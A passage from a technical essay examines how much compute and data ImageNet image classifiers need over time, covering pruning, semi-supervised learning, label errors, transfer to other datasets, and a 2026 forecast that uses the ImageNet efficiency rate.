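| 10% | 19.8% | 32.2% | 52.3% |
| 20% | 38.6% | 42.8% | 62.5% |
| 30% | 43.2% | 49.6% | 66.7% |
| 40% | 45.9% | 51.9% | – |

With 1% of the images, AlexNet did no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. Interpolating between the rows from 10% upwards shows that AlexNet needed roughly 1.2 to 2.2 times as many images as GoogLeNet to reach the same accuracy. Over the 27 months between the two networks, this is growth of 10% to 35% a year in Erdil and Besiroglu's units, well inside their interval.

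ResNet-34 did slightly better with 10% of the images than GoogLeNet did with 40%. With 20%, it comfortably beat the 56.5% accuracy that AlexNet reaches with the whole set, so it needed at most a fifth as many distinct images to match AlexNet. These comparisons mix the effects of design, training recipe and training length, and AlexNet's failure at 1% suggests that nobody had tuned it for small subsets. Still, they are good evidence that newer methods need fewer images, a change the regression was poorly suited to detect.

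The regression also undervalues images. Its coefficients imply that cutting the training set to a fifth, or 256,000 images, would lower ResNet-34's accuracy from 73.1% to about 72% at fixed compute, or to about 69% if compute fell in proportion. The measured accuracy was 62.5%. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against using their model far outside the range of their data, and a training set this small is probably well outside it.

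### Fewer labels

Researchers have made much faster progress in reducing the number of labels needed. The usual test provides labels for 1% of ImageNet-1k (about 13 images per category) or 10% (about 128 per category). The network can still train on the other images without their labels.

Many of these methods rely on contrastive learning. SimCLR (2020), for example, makes two altered versions of each image and trains the network to give similar outputs for both versions and different outputs for different images. This training needs no labels, and the network is then fine-tuned on the labelled images.

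*Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLRv2, which pre-trains a large ResNet without labels and fine-tunes it on the few labelled images. A ResNet-50 then learns from the large network's predictions on unlabelled images.

The next table shows top-1 accuracy over time. The 2016 result is from the same paper as the AlexNet and GoogLeNet subsets. The figures for 2019 and 2021 are from *Semi-supervised Contrastive Learning with Similarity Co-calibration* (2021), and those for the first version of SimCLR are from *Supervision Accelerates Pre-training in Contrastive Semi-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). The 2022 figures are from *Adversarial Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2022), which used a 200-layer ResNet with twice the usual number of channels.

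| Year | Method | 1% of labels | 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Variational autoencoder | 44.0% | 48.4% |
| 2019 | S4L-Rotation | – | 53.4% |
| 2020 | SimCLR, ResNet-50 | 50.8% | 66.1% |
| 2020 | SimCLRv2, ResNet-50 | 73.9% | 77.5% |
| 2021 | Similarity co-calibration | 60.2% | 72.1% |
| 2022 | Adversarial contrastive learning, ResNet-200 | 76.5% | 80.7% |

The 2016 method needed 40% of the labels to pass AlexNet-level accuracy, reaching 80.9% top-5 accuracy. In 2019, S4L-Rotation passed it with 10% of the labels, reaching 83.8%. In 2020, SimCLRv2 needed only 1% to exceed AlexNet's top-1 accuracy by a wide margin. The number of labels needed fell 100-fold over eight years, halving about every 14 months.

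This rate resembles the 16-month halving time for compute, but it measures annotation work. The percentages leave out the unlabelled images, so the number of distinct images did not fall. They also leave out the compute for pre-training, which is large. SimCLR's figures come from 1,000 epochs with two versions of every image. For ResNet-50 that takes

2,000 × 3.86 × 10⁹ × 1.28 × 10⁶ × 3 = 3.0 × 10¹⁹ multiply-adds,

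about 110 times AlexNet's entire training run. SimCLRv2's ResNet-50 also depended on a larger network, whose training adds to the total. Chen and colleagues found that large networks helped most when labels were scarcest, so compute was partly replacing labels.

Pre-training itself has become more efficient. SwAV, another method from 2020, reached 78.5% top-5 accuracy with 1% of the labels after 800 epochs of pre-training. The method in *Self-supervised Pre-training with Hard Examples Improves Visual Representations* (2020) beat this after 200 epochs. Schedules are still long, though. In *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026) pre-trained vision transformers for 600 epochs on ImageNet-1k before fine-tuning on 1% of the labels.

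### Dataset pruning

Dataset pruning reduces the number of distinct images in the final training run. A scoring method ranks the images, and the network trains only on the selected ones.

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, first worked out how much pruning the training set could help a single artificial neuron that learns to imitate another. With randomly chosen examples, the error is inversely proportional to their number. With a perfect difficulty score, and harsher pruning as the original collection grows, the error falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. An imperfect score limits the benefit. If the scoring neuron's weights point 20 degrees away from the correct direction, keeping less than 46% of a large collection brings no further gain. The theory also predicts that it is best to keep hard examples when data is plentiful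 and easy ones when it is scarce.

They then trained ResNet-50 on the hardest images according to different scores. The memorisation score measures how much more likely a network is to classify an image correctly if that image was in its training set. For their own score, which takes less compute, they grouped images by their features in a SwAV network and counted those far from the centre of their group as hard. The table gives top-5 accuracy.

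| Images kept | Random choice | SwAV-based score | Memorisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.8% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 90% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| 80% | 89.9% | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| 70% | 89.1% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| 60% | 88.2% | 88.5% | 89.0% |

Training on a selected 80% of the images gave almost the same accuracy as training on the full set. But removing 20% at random lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, so the choice of images mattered less than that result might imply. Accuracy typically varied by about half a point in either direction across repeated runs of the same network.

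With the number of epochs fixed, keeping 80% of the images also cuts training compute to 80%, a 1.25-fold gain. Extra passes over the smaller set improved accuracy slightly. In a separate test without class balancing, making up 60% of the missing weight updates raised accuracy from 90.20% to 90.56%. That run used 92% of the original compute, which reduced the saving from 20% to 8%. Making up all the missing updates would save no compute.

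These figures exclude the compute used to score the images. Sorscher and colleagues say the memorisation score takes too much compute to be practical. Their own score relies on a SwAV network that had already been trained on ImageNet. Another score, EL2N, averages the size of early prediction errors over several briefly trained networks. Its original recipe trained about 10 networks for about 10 epochs each, or about 100 epochs in total. Pruning 20% of the images saves the equivalent of 21 epochs in a 105-epoch run, so scoring with networks of the same size would reduce total compute only after about five training runs. Sorscher and colleagues suggest training many networks on the same pruned collection to spread out the compute used for scoring.

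### Pruning methods from 2025 and 2026

Tan and colleagues' method, InfoMax, tries to avoid choosing hard images that all resemble one another. It looks for the subset that maximises

(sum of the images' scores) − α × (sum of the similarities between pairs)

where α sets the penalty for similar images. One version gets its scores from a network trained on the full dataset. The other uses features from DINOv2, an existing network that had already trained on a much larger image collection. The table gives ResNet-34's top-1 accuracy, which was 73.1% with all the images.

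| Images kept | Random choice | EL2N | InfoMax, DINOv2 features | InfoMax, trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 72.8% | 73.3% |
| 50% | 70.3% | 67.2% | 70.5% | 72.8% |
| 30% | 66.7% | 48.8% | 68.0% | 69.4% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| 10% | 52.3% | 12.9% | 56.8% | 59.0% |

InfoMax with 20% of the images did about as well as random selection with 30%, so good selection reduced the number of images needed by a factor of roughly 1.5. EL2N's collapse at small subset sizes fits the theory that hard examples are a poor choice when data is scarce. Neither version of InfoMax reduces the number of images the whole procedure uses, since both must examine every image before discarding any.

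Other comparisons are less favourable to scoring methods. In *UNSEEN* (2025), random choice reached 70.0% accuracy with 70% of ImageNet removed, and all nine existing methods did worse. That is 3.3 points above Tan and colleagues' random-choice result for the same share of images, a larger difference than InfoMax's gain over random choice. Differences in networks and training settings can therefore matter as much as which images remain. *Adaptive Dataset Quantization* (2025) reports 69.4% for its own method with a quarter of the images, compared with 63.3% for random choice. With one-sixteenth of the images, random choice did better, at 50.3% against 49.7%.

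Results conflict even for a single method. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) reports that Dyn-Unc can remove 25% of ImageNet without reducing accuracy, and that InfoMax can remove up to 35%. In *UNSEEN*, removing 30% with Dyn-Unc gave 70.3% accuracy, almost two points below removing images at random. The 2026 paper also measured the time and energy saved per epoch after removing a random quarter of the images, so the measurements leave out the time and energy needed to score images.

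Some newer methods avoid training a network to produce scores. The method in *SubZeroCore* (2025) ranked among the best on ImageNet with 50% to 90% of the images removed. *Dataset Pruning from First Principles* (Schuller and Ganacim, 2026) notes that scores based on training need at least one pass over the full dataset. It presents an alternative that uses only distances between image features and needs no labels. On average, this method matched or beat random selection at every size tested, but the tests used CIFAR-10 and other small benchmarks, not ImageNet.

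### Choosing different images as training proceeds

Dynamic pruning repeatedly reselects which images to use during training. An image skipped in one epoch can return in another, so the method mainly saves passes rather than shrinking the dataset. *Multimodal-Guided Dynamic Dataset Pruning for Robust and Efficient Data-Centric Learning* (2025) reports 76.8% top-1 accuracy for ResNet-50 with a 60% selection ratio, compared with 76.4% for ordinary training. If the network processed only 60% as many images over the run, the saving would be 1.67-fold, excluding the compute used for selection.

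The reported pruning rate can overstate the saving. *Partial Forward Blocking* (2025), which reports a 0.6-point gain on ImageNet after pruning 30% of each batch, points out that InfoBatch, an earlier dynamic method, prunes only among images with low loss. InfoBatch's actual pruning rate is therefore about half the reported one. At a reported rate of 40%, it would remove about 20% of the images, for a saving of 1.25-fold rather than 1.67-fold.

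## How well ImageNet represents computer vision

Almost every efficiency gain described so far was measured on one collection of photographs, ImageNet. These gains matter more if the same methods also reduce the compute needed to grade eye scans or identify crop diseases, and the evidence on this is mixed. Networks rank in nearly the same order on new photographs of the same kind, and networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also do better on other collections of web images. But higher ImageNet accuracy often brings almost no benefit on images from clinics, farms and satellites. Very high accuracy targets are also problematic because about 12% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong.

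### New photographs of the same categories

Researchers have been comparing networks and choosing training settings on the same 50,000 validation images since 2012, so later networks might owe part of their accuracy to quirks of those images. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took images uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr in about the same period as the originals and paid Mechanical Turk workers to select the ones that showed each category.

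Top-1 accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points on average, but the order of the networks hardly changed. The last column of the table comes from a straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted to all the networks they tested:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

| Network | Original images | New images | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
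| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 65.4% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2% | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.5% |

Later networks lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than AlexNet did. They should have lost the most if years of tuning on the validation images had inflated their scores. Each point gained on the original images went with 1.11 points on the new ones, so the progress since AlexNet was real for photographs of this kind.

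The drop probably comes from the choice of images. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the test set, each requiring a different share of workers to have selected an image. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version with the least agreement among workers, 3.2 points lower on the middle version and 2.1 points higher on the version with the most agreement. A later analysis, cited in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020), traced the drop to a statistical bias the replication had accidentally introduced.

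Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why the order survives. Suppose the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and a network with skill s classifies an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The network's accuracy on the whole set is then

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Harder images raise μ and lower every network's accuracy, but a network with more skill still scores higher. This model is presented as an illustration rather than an explanation.

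Because the order is stable, roughly the same networks reach 42.5% on the new images as reach 56.5% on the original ones, so the ratio of their training compute should be about the same. Keeping the target at 56.5% would be a harder test, because a network needs about 69% on the original images to reach 56.5% on the new ones. Recht and colleagues tested fully trained networks, however, so their results may not apply to the 44-fold gain, which compares AlexNet with a network trained for only four epochs.

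### Other collections of web images

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), Kornblith, Shlens and Le tested 16 convolutional networks on 12 other datasets, including photographs of food, birds, cars, aircraft and textures. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. Kornblith and colleagues tested each network in three ways, by training a simple classifier on its final features, by fine-tuning the whole network, and by training the same design from scratch on the new dataset.

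They compared accuracies by their log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so that equal steps multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. On this scale, going from 98% to 99% counts about as much as going from 50% to 67%.

| Use of the network | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed features | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.96 |
| Training from scratch, all datasets | 0.55 |
| Training from scratch, datasets with under 10,000 images | 0.29 |
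| Training from scratch, larger datasets | 0.86 |

The last three rows matter most for the savings from network design, because they exclude anything the network learned from ImageNet images. Designs that do well on ImageNet also tend to do well elsewhere when there is enough training data, but with little data the relationship is too weak to distinguish from chance.

Gains from training recipes may transfer less reliably. Label smoothing, dropout and two other common settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but together they made the fixed features much worse for other tasks. The drop was about as large as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 networks. Fine-tuning made the drop smaller because it lets the features change.

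Kornblith and colleagues measured accuracy, not the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy. Their correlations make it plausible that efficiency gains carry over to similar images, but they do not give a halving time for the required compute on any of the 12 datasets.

### Images from clinics, farms and satellites

Those 12 datasets all came from the web, mostly through keyword searches. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, chose six datasets that specialists had assembled for a practical purpose. They fine-tuned 19 networks, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt and including three vision transformers, and tuned each network's settings extensively.

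The table covers only networks above 70% on ImageNet. The slope is the number of points gained on the task for each extra point on ImageNet, with every task scored from 0 to 100.

| Task | Training images | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera traps | 14,071 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 2,930 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 22,582 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
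| Melanoma in skin images | 46,372 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 17,118 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 21,600 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Ten more points on ImageNet would add roughly three points on the protein task, one on camera traps, and half a point or less on the other four.

Every network above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5% on the satellite task, so there was little left to gain. But the eye-disease task still had room for improvement. The winner of its public competition scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with doctors, where 1 is perfect. With larger images, extra data and stronger augmentation, Fang and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 0.896 and their ResNet-152 reached 0.890. Stronger augmentation alone added about 0.03, while using a better ImageNet network didn't help.

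Correlations over a narrow range of networks on a single dataset are noisy, and Kornblith's study reduced that noise by averaging over 12 datasets. This difference could explain part of the contrast between the two studies. But Fang and colleagues also found a strong correlation on CIFAR-10 using their own set-up, which suggests that the images are the main cause. Their six datasets were further from ImageNet than the earlier 12, by a standard measure of distance between image collections.

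These results are evidence against treating ImageNet accuracy as a measure of vision in general, but they do less to undermine the efficiency gains. If accuracy on a task stops rising once a network passes 70% on ImageNet, a user can choose the network above 70% that needs the least compute and keep the full efficiency gain. The winner of the cassava competition, for example, reported 89.5% for EfficientNet-B4, 89.4% for a MobileNet and 88.8% for a vision transformer. However, EfficientNets did slightly worse on the camera-trap and eye-disease tasks than their ImageNet accuracy would suggest. A direct test would require measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed score, which Fang and colleagues did not record.

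### Wrong and missing labels

Errors in the labels make an accuracy target less meaningful. Beyer, Hénaff and their co-authors relabelled the ImageNet validation set, using several networks to propose labels. They kept the original label wherever all the networks agreed with it, and asked five people to judge each proposed label for the remaining 24,889 images. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. They discarded the other 3,163 images because none of their labels survived.

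They then rescored existing networks, accepting any valid label as correct. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half of the networks, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half.

Part of the missing progress came from networks learning the annotators' habits. Most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor and a keyboard, which are ImageNet categories too. A network that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the original label 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student, a large EfficientNet, matched it 71.1% of the time, so it had learned which valid label the benchmark counts as correct.

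The most thorough relabelling is from August 2026. For Volkov, Kisel and colleagues' *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), seven trained annotators went through the whole validation set with help from detection software and language models. They found that a third of the images show more than one ImageNet category. The original label was wrong for 6,036 images:

- 2,763 images show a single category, but a different one from the label.
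- 1,387 show several categories, none of which matches the label.
- 1,886 show no ImageNet category at all.

That is 12.1% of the set, so a network that always named something in the picture could score at most 88% on the original labels, and less if it sometimes chose a different valid object from the annotators. Erdil and Besiroglu's highest target, which gave an implausible halving time of 0.67 months, was also 88%.

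Some networks score higher than 88% because they reproduce mistakes in the original labels. EVA-02, the most accurate network in Volkov and colleagues' comparison, matched the original label on about 43,940 of the 48,114 images that contain a valid category. It gave a correct answer on about 42,570 of the images whose original label is right, so at least 1,370 of its matches were on images with a wrong label. That is a third of all the wrongly labeled images in the comparison. EVA-02 had probably learned from similar mistakes in the training set.

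| Network | How it learned | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | General language model that accepts images | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | Matching images with text | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| DINOv3 | Unlabelled images | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| EfficientNetV2 | Labelled images | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| EVA-02 | Pre-training, then labelled images | 91.3% | 91.4% |

The new labels reverse the order of EfficientNetV2 and SigLIP 2, putting SigLIP 2 ahead. At high accuracy, the choice of labels can therefore determine which network reaches a target first, and compute savings partly reflect how well a network fits ImageNet's errors. The choice of labels should matter little for the 44-fold gain, because AlexNet's 56.5% is far below the limit.

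The new labels aren't final. The annotators were not experts on the many animal species, and a second round of checking was still under way. Volkov and colleagues also estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 images in Recht and colleagues' test set have wrong labels, so following the original procedure reproduced some of its errors.

### Pre-trained networks

Developers of vision systems now usually start from a network that someone else has pre-trained on a very large dataset, rather than from random weights. Examples include CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, and DINOv3. Developers then fine-tune the network or train a small classifier on its features. This splits training into one very large run, which a single organisation pays for, and many small ones.

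In the 2020 comparison on JFT-300M, even the transformer run that used the least compute took about 100 times as much as AlexNet's. A larger one took about 1,500 times as much, far more than any run in Hernandez and Brown's table.

Fine-tuning is cheap by comparison. Kornblith and colleagues used 20,000 updates with batches of 256 images. That is

20,000 × 256 = 5.12 million images,

or four ImageNet epochs, compared with the 90 of a standard run from scratch. Fang and colleagues' default was 30 epochs. On the 2,930 eye scans, this meant about 88,000 images, less than a thousandth of a standard ImageNet run. (They repeated this for many combinations of settings, so the full experiment took much more.)

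Someone who fine-tunes a network gets only part of the 44-fold gain. EfficientNet-b0 halves the operations per image, but its 22-fold reduction in training passes doesn't help the user unless it also needs fewer fine-tuning updates. The halving also applies each time the finished system classifies an image, and over the system's lifetime, classification may take more compute than fine-tuning did.

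Pre-training data can also improve accuracy where newer designs do not. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of CLIP, and one of them, a large transformer, beat all the ImageNet networks on four of the six tasks. When they compared networks of the same design, CLIP's pre-training helped on the camera trap, protein and cassava tasks. For such tasks, the cost of collecting suitable images may matter more than the number of operations needed to learn from ImageNet's 1.28 million images.

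Researchers still report ImageNet accuracy for nearly every new vision network, and Volkov and colleagues call it the field's most common measure. But researchers now use it mainly to test networks trained on other data, and MLPerf has dropped its test of training an ImageNet classifier from scratch.

### Detection, segmentation and image generation

Neither Hernandez and Brown nor Erdil and Besiroglu measured any vision task other than classification, so they give no comparable rates for object detection, segmentation (assigning every pixel to an object or background) or image generation.

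The evidence for detection is indirect. Detectors often use an ImageNet classifier as their first stage, and Kornblith and colleagues cite earlier work in which more accurate classifiers made better detectors, although other choices in the detector's design mattered more. They describe a similar but less systematic pattern for segmentation. MLPerf's detection test fixes the quality of the result, but its speedups combine better chips with better software, so they do not measure algorithmic gains.

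In image generation, a single improvement can be large, as one recent comparison shows. *Mirai* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained LlamaGen-B, a network that generates an image piece by piece, predicting each piece from the earlier ones. It added a second training goal that pushes the network's internal features to resemble features that contain information about later parts of the image. The added parts are needed only in training, so generating an image takes no extra compute.

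They measured quality by FID, the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. The ordinary network reached 5.34 after 300 epochs. One version of the new method reached 4.77 after only 80 epochs, which makes the saving in epochs at least

300 / 80 = 3.75-fold.

Yu and colleagues report a speedup of up to tenfold. This version takes its target features from an encoder already trained on other images, and neither figure includes the compute used to train that encoder. A second version, which uses a running average of the generator instead, reached 5.22 after 80 epochs, so it also beat the ordinary network's 300-epoch result, without a pretrained encoder. Both versions do some extra arithmetic at each training step.

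This result compares one method with one baseline and includes no series of earlier records, so it gives an improvement factor but no halving time. The images also came from ImageNet, so the result is weak evidence about vision beyond that dataset.

### An unusually successful benchmark?

ImageNet may show faster progress than a typical task, because thousands of researchers worked on it and people chose to measure its progress after that progress was already clear. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge this, noting that all of their tasks had received heavy investment and seen progress that everyone agreed was large. They also discuss Katja Grace's 2013 study of fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation, where better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Grace advised treating those figures as optimistic, partly because fast-moving problems attract attention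 and problems with good measures tend to improve faster.

Hernandez and Brown expect similar gains elsewhere because the techniques they credit, including normalisation, residual connections and better scaling, are "relatively task-agnostic". This is a fair argument for tasks that use similar networks, but a weaker argument that efficiency will improve at the same rate, since a technique can work on every task and still cut compute by a factor of 10 on one and a factor of 2 on another. Hernandez and Brown also allow that gains could be small on some tasks that have received less attention, such as certain kinds of reasoning.

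They also found a larger gain outside vision. In 2014, a translation system called Seq2Seq took an estimated 4.0 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. Three years later, the basic version of the Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ and matched Seq2Seq's English-to-French quality about 20% of the way through training:

4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) = 61

A 61-fold gain in three years means the compute needed halved every six months, much faster than on ImageNet. A factor of about five comes from stopping the Transformer's run early, at a point read roughly from its learning curve. If the full run is counted, the gain is 12-fold.

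The short period also makes progress in translation look faster because it ends with the Transformer, one of the largest single advances in the field. If there had been no further progress for the next four years, the 61-fold gain would have meant that the compute needed halved every 14 months over seven years, close to the ImageNet rate. ImageNet also had periods of little progress, such as the 31 months after GoogLeNet. Hernandez and Brown's other comparisons, an eightfold gain in Go and a fivefold gain in the video game Dota 2, each cover a year or less and mostly reflect one research group's work.

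*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has broader coverage, placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Its estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them. This is evidence against the idea that progress on ImageNet was exceptionally fast, but this dataset also consists mostly of popular benchmarks. None of these comparisons uses a random sample of tasks, so the size of the selection effect is unknown.

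### The ImageNet rate in a 2026 forecast

The nine-month figure is now an input to forecasts about AI as a whole. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress keep accelerating with no additional computers or human researchers. In the model, this requires two ratios to be above 1. One concerns the share of research tasks that AI can do, and the other concerns efficiency:

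efficiency returns = yearly growth in efficiency / yearly growth in research effort

Both growth rates are in natural logarithms. Tadepalli takes growth in research effort from the staff numbers of leading AI companies and sets it at 0.86. Growth in efficiency is a weighted average of four estimates:

| Estimate | Growth per year | Equivalent halving time | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to run language models at a fixed score, inferred from prices | 1.17 | 7 months | 1/2 |
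| Compute to train language models | 0.99 | 8.4 months | 1/6 |
| Language-model gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 92 months | 1/6 |
| ImageNet classification (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 0.92 | 9 months | 1/6 |

The average is 0.92, so the efficiency returns are 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, barely above the threshold. The other ratio is 3.45, which makes efficiency the likely bottleneck.

Leaving out ImageNet and rescaling the other weights changes nothing, because its rate equals the average of the rest. Replacing its rate with Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for training compute, a growth rate of 0.52 a year, lowers the average to 0.85 and the efficiency returns to 0.99, just below the threshold. Using their 15-month halving time for the compute needed to run an ImageNet classifier gives returns of almost exactly 1.00. The 15-month figure rests on a single comparison, but it is closer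 to the quantity in the model, since Tadepalli defines efficiency by the compute it takes to run AI systems, not to train them.

Tadepalli treats 1.07 as an imprecise estimate. In simulations that vary all the inputs, the efficiency returns range from 0.45 to 2.52 and exceed 1 in 56% of cases. Switching to the 16-month figure would lower that share to roughly 49%. Two earlier estimates from computer vision that Tadepalli lists, 1.2 and 1.26, also have ranges that include 1.

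The simulated range is probably still too narrow. Tadepalli averages each source's reported uncertainty but does not add the disagreement between sources, which differ 13-fold. The resulting interval for efficiency growth, 0.42 to 2.02, excludes one of the four estimates used to produce it.

Tadepalli says that none of the four figures measures exactly the right quantity, and defends the three training estimates partly on the grounds that they measure operations directly and hold performance fixed by design. The retraining experiment fits that description better than the nine-month figure, which comes from a statistical fit to published accuracies. The second estimate in the table uses the same method as the ImageNet figure, so the two are not independent. The periods also differ, since the vision data begin in 2012 and the staff numbers cover only the years since late 2022.

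The ImageNet rate has a weight of one-sixth, so it can't distort the average much. It also can't help settle whether the efficiency returns are above 1. With the other inputs unchanged, the returns fall below 1 if the ImageNet halving time is longer than about 14.6 months, and Erdil and Besiroglu's interval for that time runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months.
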